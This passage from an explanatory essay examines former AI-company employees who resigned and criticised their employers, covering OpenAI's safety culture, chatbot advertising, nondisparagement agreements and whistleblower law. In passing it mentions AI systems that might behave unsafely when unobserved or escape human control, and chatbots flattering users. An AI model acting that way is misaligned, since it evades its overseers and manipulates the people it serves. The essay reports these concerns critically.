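Robinson asks AI companies to use the safety expertise of fields such as nuclear power and aviation, where backup systems keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. Before anyone builds much more capable systems, he also wants new science to ensure that they make safe choices when nobody is watching. According to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage,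 and that it does "pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* adds that the company said it was working more with external evaluators and monitoring its models more closely.

OpenAI had paused training in the months before Robinson left, so its reply has some substance. But he would also expect a company that fixes problems as they arise to pause after an incident.

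Robinson's criticism fits the release and withdrawal of the HH update, but his argument concerns systems that escape human control. His essay supports the claim that OpenAI moves too fast, but not the claim that advertising will lead it to repeat Facebook's mistakes.

Some people found Robinson's departure persuasive because they knew him. Matias (2026) called him one of the wisest and most pragmatic people he knew, and wrote that Robinson's decision to give up on reform from inside should prompt others to act. It is reasonable to judge a friend this way, but strangers have to rely on Robinson's arguments and record, which are unusually easy to examine because his work included public documents.

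### Siegel and Belli on the earlier industry

Tom Siegel founded Google's trust and safety team, worked at the company from 2004 to 2019, and later co-founded a start-up that helps companies detect safety threats. In September 2026 he called for AI development to slow down, warning that the industry was repeating the mistakes of the social media era and might do children even greater harm. He was starting a job as the first executive director of the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, according to a Reuters interview carried by The Indian Express.

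Siegel wants Anthropic and OpenAI to check users' ages more thoroughly, and Google to let people turn off AI answers in its search engine. He also wants independent safety tests for AI products, similar to crash tests for cars. He accepts that these measures could reduce use or profits in the short term, but thinks lawsuits and regulation would cost the companies more.

Google replied that parents can turn off a child's access to its search engine and that its AI features help young people learn. That doesn't meet his request, since a parent might want a child to have ordinary search results without AI answers. OpenAI said it estimates users' ages from their accounts and behaviour as well as from what they report, and that no single method is perfect. Anthropic did not immediately respond.

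Siegel left Google before ChatGPT existed, so he has no inside knowledge of how AI companies train chatbots. He had worked on making large online services safe, and he left because he thought the industry's progress on this was levelling off. Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, help fund his new institute. That could make him more cautious about criticising them, though he criticised both companies that week.

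Luca Belli's argument is closer to Hitzig's. His first lesson from social media is that companies shouldn't control who checks them. Around 2017 platforms were giving outside researchers more access to their data, but they could take it away. Belli writes that in 2023 Twitter, by then under Elon Musk, ended free academic access to its data and began charging up to tens of thousands of dollars a month.

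Belli thinks chatbots are even harder to audit than social networks. Researchers can collect public posts from a social network, but only the user and the company can see a chatbot conversation, so researchers have to ask users to donate theirs. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI systems, still rely mainly on companies to assess themselves. Belli prefers the approach of European food law, which defines what is safe and has public authorities inspect and take samples. That approach is harder to apply to flattery, because inspectors can test food for a known poison, but there is no agreed level at which flattery becomes unsafe.

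Belli's second lesson is about privacy. A social network might guess that someone has a dog from the posts she looks at and show her an ad for a vet, but chatbot users state their preferences and problems outright. He asks what ad a chatbot will show someone who has just told it a secret she has never shared before. Many secrets fall outside the sensitive subjects that OpenAI keeps free of ads. Belli wants privacy laws in place before chatbots' business model is established. Europe's data protection rules came after social media's business model, and the United States still has no comprehensive federal privacy law.

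Siegel and Belli show that Hitzig isn't alone in making the comparison. Neither man, however, offers new evidence that OpenAI's advertising rules are weakening.

### What former employees are free to say

Until May 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreements existed. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned, which were often worth far more than their salary. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance research, refused to sign and told a journalist at Vox about the terms. After Vox published them, OpenAI apologised and began removing the harshest ones.

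Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then published a letter saying that confidentiality agreements still kept them from warning the public about risks. Platformer thought their accusations against OpenAI were thin. Kokotajlo's one specific complaint in a New York Times article about the letter was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. The agreements may explain why the group said so little, but they also make it impossible to know whether the group had more to say.

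Former employees must still protect a company's confidential information after it lifts a ban on criticism. A former OpenAI researcher can now write that advertising will corrupt ChatGPT, as Hitzig did. But the details most useful to outsiders still carry the most legal risk. If a former researcher published how heavily OpenAI weights users' approval in training, for example, the company could sue her for breaching confidentiality or revealing a trade secret.

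American law gives more protection to people who go to the authorities than to people who go to the press. Companies may not use confidentiality agreements to stop anyone from reporting to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the regulator that received Haugen's complaints about Facebook. California also protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking to a government agency. An employee who discovered that OpenAI was secretly letting advertisers influence ChatGPT's answers could therefore report it as deception. If the company had openly changed its promise first, however, she might have nothing illegal to report.

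SB 53 protects whistleblowers, and the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Friend or Tool?* calls the law a good model. But its special protections are narrow. They apply to employees whose work involves the risk of critical safety incidents, and they mainly cover reports of catastrophic danger, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A researcher worried that ads were exploiting lonely users would probably fall outside both limits.

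Money can also discourage criticism without any agreement to stay silent. Shares in a private company are hard to sell without its cooperation, so former employees who still own some have a reason to stay on good terms with it. Others hope to work in the same small industry again. If critics had less to lose, a public resignation would be slightly weaker evidence of sincerity, but people could reveal much more, and the public would be better off.

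### Did leaving change anything?

Kokotajlo had the clearest success. He exposed a specific document with terms that embarrassed OpenAI and that the company could easily change. Haugen's disclosures also had consequences. State attorneys general announced an investigation of Instagram the month after she testified, although they had other concerns and sources.

No known change to OpenAI's advertising policy can be traced to Hitzig. Between her resignation and December 2026, the company extended ads to 89 countries and relaxed its rule on health. In October, The Information's *OpenAI Accelerates Ad Sprint With Meta Hires, Slashed Prices* described many new products for advertisers over the preceding months. There is no sign that her speaking out slowed OpenAI's expansion of ads, though it may have.

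The first political inquiry also came before Hitzig resigned. Senator Edward Markey wrote to AI companies in January to ask about their plans for ads in chatbots. He warned that ads might look identical to a chatbot's other replies, according to his office. But Hitzig did draw attention, and she gave the public a clear prediction to judge OpenAI against. The Decoder expected the debate to bring plenty of scrutiny to the company's ad practices.

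The Center for Humane Technology's *OpenAI’s plans for “erotica” proves why trust isn’t enough* used Adler's essay to argue for safety laws, which the group already supported. It is hard to tell whether departing employees persuade their colleagues. Robinson wrote that he agreed with others who had recently left, but they may have influenced him, or they may all have reacted to the same incidents.

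### The case for staying

Employees who stay can change a product before anyone uses it. Krueger and Adler did so in the debates that led to the 2021 ban on adult content. In June 2025 Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave colleagues a presentation on protecting vulnerable users. He told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that employees afterwards described the experiences of relatives and friends and offered to help. Employees then made GPT-5 better at recognising distress, and no resignation is known to have helped ChatGPT's users as much.

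Voice also failed at OpenAI, most clearly when managers released HH despite staff concerns. Hirschman described a subtler failure among American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War. They stayed because they hoped to moderate the policy, but their objections became predictable and their superiors learned to discount them. A safety team can end up in the same position if managers always consult it and never follow its advice.

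Companies can also weaken employees' voice by reorganising. Platformer describes a pattern at Meta, Google and Twitter in which the companies hired idealistic people to build safeguards, gradually lost interest, and spread the work across other teams when the staff complained. Futurism reported that OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team in February 2026 and made the team's leader the company's "chief futurist". OpenAI had created the team to help ensure that AI benefits humanity. The reorganisation left the company with one fewer group that had a clear duty to object, though it doesn't by itself show that OpenAI cared less about the work.

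Robinson thought he should have stayed and fought for a change of culture, but found this next to impossible at the pace OpenAI was moving, according to *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* in Tom's Hardware. For people working on ads, whether to stay may depend on whether managers will let them run tests whose results could count against a launch. An employee who can get such a test run, and get a bad result acted on, will probably do more good by staying. If managers refuse to run the test, their refusal is worth telling the public about, if the law allows.
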